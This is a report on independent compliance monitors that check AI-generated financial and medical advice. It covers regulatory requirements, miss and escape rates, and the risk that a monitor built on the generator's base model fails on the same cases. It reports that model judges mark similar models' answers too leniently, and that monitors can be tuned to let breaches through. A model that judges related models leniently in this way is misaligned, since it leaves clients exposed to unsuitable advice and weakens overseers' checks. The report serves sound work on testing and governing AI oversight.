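# Independent compliance monitoring in AI advice systems: what independence requires and how to show it

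## AI advice systems, their compliance monitors and the three senses of independence

An AI advice system is software that takes a person's question and circumstances and suggests what to do, such as which fund to buy or whether to stop taking a painkiller. Financial and medical rules restrict what a suggestion may contain and specify whom it must suit. Some firms therefore use one component, the generator, to write each suggestion and another, the monitor, to check it against the rules, either before or after the person sees it. Designers often describe the monitor as independent. This can mean that different people are responsible for the monitor and the generator, that nobody on the advice side can interfere with the monitor, or that the monitor does not make the same mistakes as the generator. Each of these properties has to be shown separately, because evidence for one is not evidence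 for the others.

Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey published in October 2026 by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator for financial firms. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are software that carries out several steps of a task without a person directing each one. These agents mostly supported decisions that people made and executed, and only 2% of the firms reported agents with broad autonomy. Controls on data before deployment were more common than monitoring afterwards. The survey covers every use of AI at the participating firms, so it is only a rough guide to AI in advice.

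### One suggestion, from question to delivery

A hypothetical 61-year-old client asks her bank's app where to put £40,000. She has ticked the box for high risk tolerance, but her file also shows that she retires in two years, has no other savings and will need the money to clear her mortgage.

The system first retrieves her data (balances, holdings, questionnaire answers and current prices) and condenses it into a client summary. One reason to keep this summary short is that a language model's reasoning can break down as more information goes in, according to *How We Built the First AI Financial Advisor with Full-Context Reasoning*, an undated account by Origin, a US investment adviser, of its own system.

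The generator drafts a suggestion from the summary, its instructions and any documents the system has fetched. Suppose it proposes 85% in a global share fund. That is a breach, meaning a suggestion that breaks a rule applying to the advice. The example is realistic. *One Size Fits None* (2026), a study of language models acting as financial advisers, found that the models' allocations mainly followed the client's self-reported risk tolerance and took little account of the rest of the client's situation. Suitability standards also cover capacity for risk, including the client's resources, her time horizon and how soon she needs cash, so a draft can match her stated preference and still be unsuitable.

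The draft then goes to the monitor, together with the rules and some version of the client's data. The monitor returns a verdict, such as "compliant" or "breach", and may give a reason. The monitor may be another language model, a set of coded rules or both. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (2026), a design for automated portfolio recommendations, uses both. Fixed limits, such as a default ceiling of $5,000 on a single order, apply before the software constructs any order, and a language model in a structurally separate part of the system reviews each recommendation.

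The gate is the point in the software that acts on the verdict by releasing the suggestion, blocking it or sending it to a person. Sending suggestions to a person matters in doubtful cases. HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025), a report by Hong Kong's banking supervisor on trials at ten banks, describes one bank that used a model in its anti-money-laundering checks to decide whether matched information concerned the same person or company. The model's "Not Sure" answers were often wrong. The bank set an uncertainty threshold that sent ambiguous cases to compliance experts, and used their decisions to refine the model.

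The last step is the log entry, which should record at least the question, the data the system retrieved, the draft, the verdict and the gate's action. In the invented case, a working monitor flags the 85%, the gate holds back the draft, and the client receives either a revised suggestion or a call from an adviser.

### Language models and shared base models

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, selects one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers, which the developer sets by running the program on a large body of text and correcting them where the predictions are poor. The result is a base model. Companies adapt it with written instructions (a prompt) or a shorter round of training on their own examples (fine-tuning). One bank in the HKMA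 trials fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, on 1,000 sample narratives to draft reports of suspicious transactions. The drafts' scores rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86 on two standard measures of how closely a text matches a human-written one, where 1 is the best score.

Two models share a base model when both started from the same original training. If that bank had fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-32B to write advice and another to check it, the two would have behaved quite differently, but most of their information about pensions or tax would still have come from the same text, with the same gaps. The writer and checker are even more alike when a firm uses one model for both tasks, with a different prompt for each. These similarities don't prove that the two will make errors on the same cases, but they are a good reason to test whether they do. The FCA expects firms to understand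 their reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

### Before or after release, to a client or to an adviser

A monitor that works before release can prevent harm, but the client waits while it runs. One that reviews afterwards has more time and often more information, but the client has already received the non-compliant advice, and the firm can only correct it and, where necessary, compensate the client. Some systems do both. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes Polaris, a Hippocratic AI system that talks to patients by telephone. During a call, one checker queries the clinic's scheduling system to confirm that an appointment exists, and can repair a mismatch while the patient is still on the line. It has only the transcript so far, while a different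 checker reconciles the paperwork after the call with the whole conversation available. An earlier paper on the same system, *Polaris* (2024), gives speed as one motive for this kind of arrangement, since average delay falls when the supporting models need not run at every utterance.

Review after delivery often covers only a sample. *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025), the law firm Debevoise's advice to brokers and investment advisers, suggests that compliance staff periodically review samples of recommendations based at least partly on generative AI.

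Who receives a suggestion matters as much as the timing. Some systems send it to a human adviser, who decides what to tell the client. The law firm Debevoise recommends that a qualified professional evaluate each suggestion independently and write down their own rationale, with a second signature in sensitive cases. The firm concedes that models can produce time-sensitive recommendations faster than people can review them, so careful review may cost the client part of the value of the trade. An adviser who starts from a finished draft may also simply accept it, in which case the human check adds little.

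When a suggestion goes straight to the client, the monitor may be the last check before it arrives. In *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application*, no change reaches the brokerage account until the user has seen the rationale and the tax effect and confirmed it. This protects users from trades they did not want, but only weakly from unsuitable advice. The client in the example above would probably have confirmed the 85% because she had asked for high risk.

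### Misses, false alarms and escapes

A monitor makes a miss when it passes a breach as compliant, and a false alarm when it flags a compliant suggestion as a breach. An escape is a failure of the whole system, in which the generator produces a breach that reaches the recipient, whether client or adviser. A miss can occur without an escape, as when a firm tests its monitor on a made-up suggestion and the error harms nobody. An escape can also occur without a miss, as when the monitor correctly flags a breach an hour after delivery.

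In a hypothetical firm, the generator makes 10,000 retail investment suggestions in one month, of which 200 (2%) are breaches. The monitor checks every suggestion before release and the gate always applies its verdict, so a breach escapes if and only if the monitor misses it. To measure the monitor, the firm asks specialists to write seeded cases (test suggestions with a known breach) without using the generator. The monitor misses 5% of these cases. It also raises false alarms on 3% of compliant suggestions, or 294 of the month's 9,800.

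The number of escapes is the number of suggestions, times the share that are breaches, times the share of those breaches that the monitor misses. If the generator's own breaches are no harder to catch than the seeded ones, the firm should expect

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 10 escapes.

The firm then has people re-examine all 10,000 suggestions, and they find 37 missed breaches. Bad luck is not a plausible explanation, because even 17 would be unusual if the monitor's true miss rate were 5% on 200 separate breaches.

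| | Expected if failures are independent | Found by full review |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that the monitor stops | 190 | 163 |
| Escapes | 10 | 37 |
| False alarms | 294 | 294 |
| All flagged suggestions | 484 | 457 |
| Breaches among released suggestions | 0.11% | 0.39% |

Without the full review, the firm would have had little reason to worry. Its staff would have checked 457 flagged suggestions and confirmed 163 breaches. If they trusted the 5% miss rate, they would have taken 163 to be 95% of all breaches and estimated a total of about 172, with about 9 missed. The monitor actually missed 37, about four times as many. A random sample of 500 released suggestions would not have revealed much either, since it would have contained only about two of the 37. Later sections explain why the monitor missed 37 of the 200 breaches rather than the 10 that a 5% miss rate implies.

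### Three senses of independence

Organisational independence means that the people responsible for the monitor do not report to those responsible for the generator and are not paid according to its results. Banks have long organised human controls this way, with risk and compliance staff (the "second line") overseeing the business units from outside. In Computer Weekly's *Using AI agents as judges in GenAI workflows*, Ranil Boteju, chief data and analytics officer at the UK's Lloyds Banking Group, likens the bank's "agent as a judge" to a second-line colleague. One model produces an answer, and different models score it against FCA guidelines and the bank's internal rules. The comparison fits the judges' task but doesn't show who runs them or to whom those people report. Aveni, the start-up that develops a financial language model for Lloyds, also worked with the bank on the judges, so whenever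 that model writes the answer, the writer and the judges share a supplier.

A monitor can be organisationally independent without being independent in the other two senses. Suppose a firm's compliance department owns the monitor, answers to the chief risk officer and earns no sales bonus. But the monitor runs on the advice team's servers, where the advice engineers can edit its prompt, and in tests it misses the generator's breaches far more often than seeded ones.

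Functional independence means that the generator and its team cannot change the monitor, bypass it, or deprive it of the computing power, data or time it needs to check every suggestion. A second firm might achieve this by denying the advice team access to the monitor's code, giving the monitor its own computing capacity, and having the gate release nothing without a verdict. The monitor would still lack the other two kinds of independence if its engineers reported to the head of advice, who set their bonuses by sales, and if they built it on the generator's base model and it shared that model's blind spots. The engineers could make the monitor lenient from the start, so nobody would need to tamper with it. The head of advice could also put pressure on them, so even the functional independence might not last.

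A monitor has failure independence if it is no more likely to miss a breach because this particular generator produced it. The monitor in the running example does not, because it misses about 5% of the seeded cases but 37 of the generator's own 200 breaches, or 18.5%. Only the monitor's results on real and seeded breaches can show whether it has failure independence. Organisation charts and lists of access permissions are not evidence of it.

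Even a fairly informal company might pass that test. Suppose a start-up's founder writes both the generator's prompt and a monitor made of coded rules, which takes the client's age and cash needs directly from the account records. If the rules are good, they may catch the generator's breaches as reliably as rules written by someone else. But the founder can also switch them off in any month when sales are slow, so the monitor has failure independence but lacks the other two kinds.

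A model that checks its own answer is the opposite case. Banks in the HKMA trials prompted the model to critique its first response against the source material before giving a final one. This can remove some errors, but the same model writes and checks the answer using the same input. HKMA describes such prompting as a mitigation and recommends further layers for high-stakes uses.

Separate models may still share dependencies, which are things both components rely on, such as a base model, training data, the client summary, the text of the rules or a supplier. In an anecdote published in Advisor Perspectives, a wealth manager's AI assistant produced an account summary that mixed up two households with the same surname, and a human adviser caught the error before the summary went out. An automated monitor given the same blended data would have found that the draft matched the file. The anecdote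 comes from the head of an AI engineering firm, does not name the wealth manager and has not been independently confirmed.

### What deployed systems do today

Origin, which advises US consumers through a registered investment adviser, follows a sequence very close to the one described above. Its software retrieves the user's accounts and live market data, sends the question to specialised agents and drafts an answer with models from several suppliers. A "Compliance Gateway" then applies 138 automated checks, covering numerical accuracy, suitability, disclosure and privacy, before the answer reaches the user. Origin logs the query, the data accessed and the check results, and keeps the log for seven years. The system cannot move money, so the user decides whether to act.

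At Origin, models from different suppliers also check one another's output, and they may have different blind spots, but the company's account contains no figure that would confirm this. The headline figure, an average of 98.3% on questions in the style of the US financial planners' examination, measures how well the system answers, not how many bad answers the gateway stops. In its account, the company gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate and does not say who is responsible for the checks.

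There is even less evidence from Lloyds. Reuters' *Lloyds pilots AI investment guidance tool as UK regulator studies impact* (2026) describes a pilot with a small group of customers of Scottish Widows, the bank's pensions and investments arm, but does not mention the judge agents. Boteju told Computer Weekly that the bank was still refining them. Scottish Widows is also in the second group of firms whose AI applications the FCA is testing in live use. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027.

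Polaris, a health care system, combines a core conversation model with over thirty supervisor models for matters such as overdose, drug identification and the decision to hand a call to a human. Mukherjee and colleagues, who work for the company that built it, report error rates from audits of live patient calls. Medication errors fell from 3.1% with the core model alone to 0.01% with the full system, and errors in deciding whether to hand a call to a human fell from 7.4% to 0.07%. If the figures are right, the supervisor models greatly reduce both kinds of error.

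These figures still do not give a miss rate, because the supervisors have two jobs. *Polaris* explains that they double-check the main model and also supply it with medical context that helps it avoid errors. The fall from 3.1% to 0.01% therefore combines breaches prevented with breaches caught, and the totals do not show how much each contributed. Two other error rates in the same results were identical with and without the additional models, at 18.0% for navigating automated telephone menus and 7.3% for recognising spoken medical terms. The second matters more for a monitor, because a supervisor that works from the same transcript as the core model starts with the same misheard words. Mukherjee and colleagues remark that many apparent errors of reasoning begin as errors of input, such as a misheard medication.

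## What rules on advice and supervision already require

Financial firms had to follow rules on who may check whom long before they used language models. The binding rules concern people, such as compliance officers and branch supervisors, and do not mention software that checks advice. The closest description of a software monitor is in a consultation paper, which has no legal force.

Two of the main texts are binding. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) adds detailed rules to MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. FINRA's *3110. Supervision* applies to US broker-dealers that belong to FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body.

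Banks also have guidance on testing the models they use. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, issued *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). In the US, the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published the paper on AI, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

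| Text | Legal force | Applies to | Independence it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Article 22 | Binding | Investment firms in the EU | Organisational, and much of functional |
| FINRA, Rule 3110 | Binding on members | US broker-dealers | Organisational |
| Prudential Regulation Authority | Supervisory expectation | Banks that may use their own models to calculate capital | Organisational, for those who test models |
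| Federal Reserve, 2026 | Guidance, not enforceable | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Organisational, loosely |
| FSB | Proposal | Financial institutions of all types | Organisational, with a hint of failure independence |

### Compliance staff under Article 22

Article 22 of the European Commission's regulation requires an investment firm to maintain a permanent compliance function that "operates independently", and sets five conditions for this. The function must have the authority, resources, expertise and access to information it needs. The firm's management body appoints and replaces the compliance officer. The function reports directly to that body when it detects a significant risk that the firm will break the rules. People in the compliance function may not take part in the services they monitor. The way the firm sets their pay must not compromise, or be likely to compromise,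 their objectivity.

The last two conditions protect organisational independence. The condition on authority, resources and access also covers much of functional independence. If the advice team could withhold client data from a monitor that compliance staff rely on, those staff would not have access to all relevant information. None of the conditions concerns failure independence, so a compliance officer who misunderstands a pension rule in the same way as the adviser can satisfy all five.

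The ban on taking part and the condition on pay apply to "relevant persons", such as the firm's directors and employees. A monitor is not a relevant person, but whoever writes its prompt or sets its limits usually is. If the compliance function relies on the monitor, an engineer who works on both the monitor and the generator is arguably taking part in a service they also monitor.

A small firm may be exempt from the conditions on compliance staff's pay and their involvement in the services they monitor if it can show that these conditions are disproportionate to its business and that its compliance function remains effective. It must then assess whether the arrangement compromises that effectiveness, and review the assessment regularly. A start-up founder who writes both the generator's prompt and the monitor's rules might therefore be acting lawfully. But the exemption does not cover the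 requirements on authority, resources and access, so the founder would find it much harder to justify switching the monitor off when sales are slow.

Article 22 also requires the compliance function to advise and assist the staff who provide investment services, a duty in tension with its independence. A compliance specialist may therefore help draft the generator's instructions on suitability and later check advice that follows them. This probably does not count as taking part in the service, since advising the business is one of the function's listed tasks. But if the specialist has misread a rule, both the advice and the check will contain the same error.

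Other articles of the same regulation apply more directly to software because they concern systems rather than persons. Article 21 requires firms to monitor and regularly evaluate the "adequacy and effectiveness" of their systems and internal control mechanisms. A monitor that decides whether advice goes out is surely an internal control mechanism, and a firm that has never measured the monitor's miss rate would struggle to show that it had evaluated the monitor's effectiveness. The article sets no method or pass mark for the evaluation. Article 24 also requires, where proportionate, an internal audit function separate from the firm's other functions, which could examine a monitor that the compliance department runs.

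A firm that buys its monitor remains responsible for it. Under Article 31, a firm that outsources a critical or important function stays fully responsible for its obligations, and a function is critical or important if a defect in it would materially impair the firm's compliance. A monitor that controls the release of all advice seems to meet that test. The regulation exempts "standardised services", but its examples are market information and price feeds, neither of which involves judging whether advice is suitable.

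The FCA's handbook sets near-identical conditions for UK firms. Practitioners still treat the ban on compliance staff taking part in the activities they monitor as a matter of staffing. Matheson's *MiFID Compliance Function Assessment Checklist* (2026), which the law firm wrote for boards, has an entry on whether they do. It also covers stand-in arrangements for when the compliance officer is away. A firm that monitors with software needs an equivalent plan for when that software is down.

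### FINRA's ban on supervising one's own work

FINRA's rule requires separation between individuals, whereas Article 22 requires it between a department and the business. Each broker-dealer must have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance, and must assign every registered person to a supervisor. Its procedures must prohibit supervisors from supervising their own activities, reporting to anyone they supervise, or having that person decide their pay or continued employment.

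The rule also requires a firm to have procedures that stop conflicts of interest from compromising supervision. It lists three possible sources of conflict: the supervised person's position, the revenue that person generates, and any compensation the supervisor may derive from that person. The rule is evidently aimed at supervisors who are reluctant to challenge a top seller. The people in charge of a generator's monitor could be similarly reluctant to challenge the generator if it brings in most of the firm's new business.

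If a firm cannot comply because of its size or a supervisor's seniority, it must document its reasons and explain how supervision otherwise meets the rule. FINRA expects this to arise mostly at one-person firms and with the most senior executives, who have nobody above them.

The rule covers "associated persons". The generator is not one, but the rule can still apply to the people who work with it. Suppose the head of advice approves the generator's prompt and also signs off the suggestions that the monitor flags. On a natural reading, they are supervising their own activities, even though the generator produces the suggestions. If they delegate the sign-off to a junior whose bonus they decide, that conflicts with the ban on supervising one's own boss.

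A monitor could also serve as a tool of supervision under the rule. A registered principal (a supervisor with the required registration) must review the firm's investment transactions and record the review in writing. The principal need not examine each transaction in detail if the firm has a reasonably designed, risk-based system that focuses review on the areas with the greatest number and risk of violations. A monitor that selects cases for the principal could be part of such a system.

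Whether the system is reasonably designed would then depend heavily on the share of breaches the monitor misses, because a principal who looks only at flagged cases never sees those breaches.

FINRA allows a supervisor to delegate some tasks in the review of correspondence to unregistered people. The supervisor remains responsible and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the delegates do the work properly. Merely opening a message is not sufficient review. The provision does not extend to delegation to software, but it would be odd if a supervisor could meet the duty by accepting a program's verdicts without reading them, when opening the messages is not enough.

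### Guidance on testing models

Bank guidance on independence concerns validation, which means testing whether a model works, rather than day-to-day checking of its output. If applied to an advice system, the guidance would require someone other than the monitor's developers to test the monitor.

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) set out this separation. Under it, validators were generally supposed to have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. Developers could do part of the validation work if an independent party critically reviewed that work and did further checks. Its central principle was "effective challenge", which depended on the validators' incentives, competence and influence, so a competent validator whom others were free to ignore would not meet it.

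US regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new text still calls for effective challenge and "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". But it states that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is rather than on how the organisation is structured. Failure to follow the guidance will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, but regulators may still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

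The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. Its definition of a model also excludes deterministic, rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance therefore does not cover monitors that are large language models, or most monitors made of coded rules. It would cover a conventional statistical classifier that estimates the probability of a breach. A large bank that used all three would have federal guidance on validation only for the classifier.

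Banks still cannot leave the other two untested, because the regulators add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. The OCC, which regulates US national banks, issued the same guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). More may follow, since the bulletin also announced plans for a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

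In one passage of its new text, the Federal Reserve comes close to the idea of failure independence. It asks banks to consider the combined risk from their models, including reliance on "common assumptions, data, or methodologies" that could affect several models at once. A generator and a monitor that share a base model and a client summary have this problem. The passage does not require banks to test whether two particular models fail on the same cases. Because the text excludes generative AI, the passage also does not formally apply to the advice systems for which it would be most useful, though a bank could still apply the principle to them.

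In the UK, independent validation is the fourth of the Prudential Regulation Authority's five principles. KPMG (2023) summarises it as ongoing, independent and effective challenge to a model's development and use. Whoever approves a model must also make sure that the firm acts on the validators' recommendations, which gives the validators some of the influence described in the 2011 US guidance. As published in May 2023, however, the policy applies only to firms with approval to use internal models for their regulatory capital.

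Many advice firms therefore fall outside both sets of bank guidance. Origin, for example, advises through a registered investment adviser, which is not a bank, and registering as an adviser does not make it a broker-dealer under FINRA's rule. Its 138 checks may be excellent, but none of the guidance described here would require anyone outside the development team to test them.

### Statements about AI in particular

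The FSB published its proposal on 10 June 2026 and offers its 12 practices as options rather than a standard. Firms must still meet their duties under local law. Comments closed on 22 July, and the FSB plans to publish the final report in October (FSB, 2026).

Under the FSB's practice on human oversight, firms assign the monitoring of a deployed AI system to staff who did not help design or develop it, to promote objectivity. This is weaker than Article 22, because someone who did not work on a system can still report to its developers. The FSB also says that oversight is meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests rewarding overseers for the quality of their decisions and investigating those who always approve an agent's recommendations unchanged.

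The FSB also expects software to do some of the monitoring. In its "AI-in-the-loop" approach, software raises alerts and people respond to them. For generative and agentic systems, the FSB accepts that monitoring may need to be continuous or that AI may need to perform it, while the institution and the individuals in charge remain accountable. This AI is similar to the monitor in an advice system. But the practice does not require the monitoring AI to differ from the AI it monitors, so a bank could follow it using two copies of the same model.

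The FSB's practice on performance is a better basis for such a condition. In it, the FSB recommends benchmarking, which means comparing a model's output with another model's. The comparison is most helpful when the other model provides a different perspective, for example by using different data or methods. The same holds for a monitor. Its agreement with the generator is weak evidence if both rely on the same client summary.

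The same recommended practice is for firms to set performance thresholds before they see the results, where possible. If the firm in the running example had set 8% in advance as the highest acceptable miss rate on real breaches, it would have had to decide what to do about the 18.5% it found. A firm that chooses its threshold after the review can excuse a high miss rate by arguing that this generator's breaches were unusually hard to detect.

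The FSB's examples show that current testing practice is far from a test of failure independence. In one, a firm uses a language model to summarise financial documents. Employees compare the summaries with the originals, specialists judge the technical points, and testers repeat the same query hours or days apart to see whether the answers stay similar. The firm then requires a person to review every output before it circulates. Repeating a query is a sensible check on stability, but it would not reveal that a monitor consistently passes the same breach.

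In another of the FSB's examples, staff try to make AI agents take forbidden actions, and the firm keeps the agents away from customers and from work that requires legal or regulatory compliance. An advice system involves both. The remaining example compares a new fraud-detection model with the older one it replaces by counting false alarms and missed frauds. None of the three examples compares a component's errors with those of the component that checks it.

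The FCA expects firms to understand their reliance on a single model. The HKMA advises adding further layers of checks where a model critiques its own answer in a high-stakes use. Both statements address part of the problem by dealing with a shared dependency, but neither specifies who should run the extra check or how different it should be.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Once the high-risk provisions apply, providers will have to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and pricing their life or health insurance, but not investment advice. A system that advises patients can be high-risk without being on that list, if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 14 concerns oversight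 by people, so a software monitor could support that oversight but not replace it.

### Whether duties written for people carry over to software

The binding rules concern people, so their relevance to a software monitor depends on their purpose. Regulators forbid self-review and restrict the pay of compliance staff because a checker with something to gain tends to overlook breaches. If a software monitor can be biased for similar reasons, the same precautions make sense.

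An obvious objection to separating a software monitor from the advice team is that software has no bonus, job or friendships with sales staff to bias its results. On this view, separation would not make the monitor more objective.

The objection overlooks how a monitor comes to be strict or lenient. Suppose a firm builds one that estimates the probability *p* that a suggestion is a breach. The firm assigns a cost *M* to each miss and a cost *F* to each false alarm. Passing the suggestion has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The monitor keeps the expected cost as low as possible by flagging whenever

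*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the firm treats missing a breach as 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the monitor flags every suggestion with more than a 5% chance of being a breach. If the advice team complains about delays and persuades the firm to treat the two errors as equally bad, the monitor flags only suggestions that are more likely than not to be breaches. The firm would then release a suggestion with a 30% chance of being a breach, which it would have held back under the original setting. This change makes the monitor as lenient as a supervisor paid by the sales team, even though the monitor has no financial incentive.

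A supplier's interests can have the same effect. A company that sells a firm both the generator and the monitor has little reason to make the monitor good at exposing the generator's faults, since each flagged draft reflects badly on the generator. Even without intending any harm, the company may tune the monitor on examples that its own generator handles well.

In both cases the bias originates with people, so the legal argument doesn't depend on whether a program can have a conflict of interest. The rules on pay and reporting lines can apply to whoever chooses the monitor's training target, threshold and supplier. Applying them this way is a fairly modest extension of Article 22 if those people already belong to the compliance function. If they belong to the advice team or an outside supplier, the article's wording offers less support, and a regulator would have to rely on firms' general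 duties to have effective controls and to remain responsible for outsourced work.

The FSB takes the comparison with people further, suggesting that firms with many AI agents adapt their human-resources controls to treat the agents as "synthetic employees". This works for some controls, such as giving each agent an identity and defined permissions, but less well for a compliance officer's protections. A human officer who finds a serious problem can refuse to sign, go to the management body or resign. A monitor can do none of this unless someone has built a route for its alerts to reach the board, and the people who built the route can usually remove it.

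Software is also easier to test than the officer, because a firm can run it on thousands of seeded cases overnight and count the misses. Such evidence is hard to gather about a person's judgement, and rules on pay and reporting lines partly substitute for it. This lends some support to the US regulators' preference for rigour over structure. But someone has to choose the cases, run the test and report an embarrassing result. If that person answers to the head of advice, they have the same conflict of interest that the rules on reporting lines are meant to prevent.

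The analogy is weakest on self-review. An employee who checks their own work may have a motive to overlook an error, and may also miss it for the same reason they made it. A colleague usually lacks that motive and often has different training and experience, whereas a second copy of a language model has the same training as the first. If a regulator extended FINRA's rule to software without changing it, a firm could claim to comply by giving the second copy a new prompt and designating it the supervisor.

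## Choosing the monitor: another model, fixed rules or both

A firm can choose from five kinds of monitor: the generator checking its own drafts, a second copy of the generator, a model from another supplier, a small trained classifier, or rules written as code. These options differ in how much the monitor shares with the generator. The range of breaches a monitor can judge also matters, and a coded rule can judge far fewer kinds than a language model can. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from exam questions and programming problems, and tests on advice are scarce.

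### The generator checking itself

Banks in the HKMA trials had a model critique its own first answer. In an advice system, the firm would instruct the generator to list any rules its draft breaks and then rewrite the draft. This requires only extra text and time, not a second model, but both steps rely on the same training, client summary and conversation.

Having a model review its own drafts can remove most errors of certain kinds. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, gave three language models a standing instruction about the form of their answers, such as a word limit or a forbidden word, followed by a user's message that conflicted with it. The models were supposed to follow the standing instruction. When each model checked its drafts against that instruction and rewrote them where necessary, failures fell by 81% to 99%. On ordinary requests, the review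 added 48% to the median response time.

One of their smaller experiments suggests why it worked. A standing instruction told a model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, to answer only in English, and a later message asked for an answer in French. With one unrelated exchange between the two, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and with eight it never did. Yet when the researchers asked it whether an answer broke the instruction, it was almost always right. The model could still find the instruction, but applied it reliably only when that was all it was asked to do. An advice generator that omits a risk warning at the end of a long conversation may be making a similar error, and self-checking should catch many of these.

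Self-checking should help less when the model's information is wrong. If its training data contain an outdated pension allowance, the model will probably draft advice with the old figure and then approve it. Kariyappa and Suh saw a similar failure when standing instructions told the models not to disclose a protected phrase. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes quoted the phrase while refusing the user's request, and it often passed such refusals when it reviewed them.

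Numerical limits are another weak point. In *BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), three models built portfolios from 16 exchange-traded funds for conservative, moderate and aggressive investors. The prompts nudged the models towards a common mistake, such as enthusiasm for small companies, and each type of investor had limits on volatility, fees and concentration. Having the models critique their own drafts tended to reduce failures, but every conservative portfolio in the 21 test scenarios still broke at least one limit, whatever the model or prompting method. The conservative limits were very tight, and rereading an answer is a poor way to calculate a portfolio's volatility.

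A reduction of 81% to 99% shows that a dependent monitor can be well worth having, but it is not evidence of independence. The monitor in the running example achieves a reduction of 81.5%, yet it is nearly four times as likely to miss one of the generator's breaches as it is to miss a seeded one.

A dependent monitor can also fail without warning. If an update to the shared base model introduces an error about a tax rule, the generator starts making the mistake and the monitor stops catching it on the same day.

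### A second copy of the same model

A second copy of the generator's model runs separately, with its own instructions, and can read the draft without the conversation that led to it. This keeps a long conversation from causing errors in the check and makes it easier to deny the advice team access to the monitor's prompt. The firm pays for one more model call per suggestion, and the copy will still tend to make the same factual errors as the generator.

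Kariyappa and Suh also tried a parallel version. While one run of the model begins the answer, another reads the same conversation and looks only for conflicts between instructions. This added just 17% to the response time, but the second run never reads the draft, so it cannot catch a breach that originates there. In an advice system, it might flag a client's request to borrow money to buy shares, but not a recommendation by the generator to put 85% in a share fund.

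The most direct evidence on copies comes from programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five languages, using three prompt styles, and recorded which tests each program failed. They then combined programs by majority vote, so a group of three failed a test only if at least two of its programs did.

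The researchers used the programs' individual failure rates to calculate how much voting would improve reliability if failures were independent, then compared this with the actual improvement. Groups of three achieved 43% of the predicted gain and groups of five achieved 44%. When every program in a group came from the same model, the figures fell to 27% and 24%. Changing the style of prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that a firm is unlikely to create an independent monitor by rewording a model's instructions.

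Groups of five programs from a single model were still fully correct more often than mixed groups (94% against 91%), perhaps because the strongest models supplied more of the usable programs. Similarly, a firm might let less non-compliant advice through with a strong model and its copy than with two weaker models from different suppliers, even though the strong pair is less independent.

A monitor that is a copy of the advice model may also be too lenient. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on software security, cites research in which language models recognised their own text and scored it more favourably than human judges did.

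### A model from another supplier

A monitor bought from another supplier usually has a different base model from the generator. Like a second copy of the generator, it can try to judge any kind of breach, including unsuitable advice. But it also requires a second contract, means another company handles client data, and adds another model to retest whenever it changes.

The two models may still have much in common even if they come from different suppliers. Ghanem points out that suppliers typically train on overlapping public text and sometimes adapt their models from a common base. The firm may also give both models the same documents and instructions. He regards a different supplier as weak evidence of independence and recommends measuring independence for each pair of models.

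Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It has to allow for chance. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree in this sense on 82% of questions. In its simplest form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

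If the two models actually agreed on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would. The full version also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer and treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine models then acted as judges. Each marked 39 models' written answers to exam questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. Models more similar to the judge got higher marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, since better models deserve higher marks and also tend to resemble good judges. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice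 version of the questions (51% against 41%).

In a compliance monitor, undeserved approval of this kind would mean missed violations. The study doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher marks, and its judge models date from 2024. But better models may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

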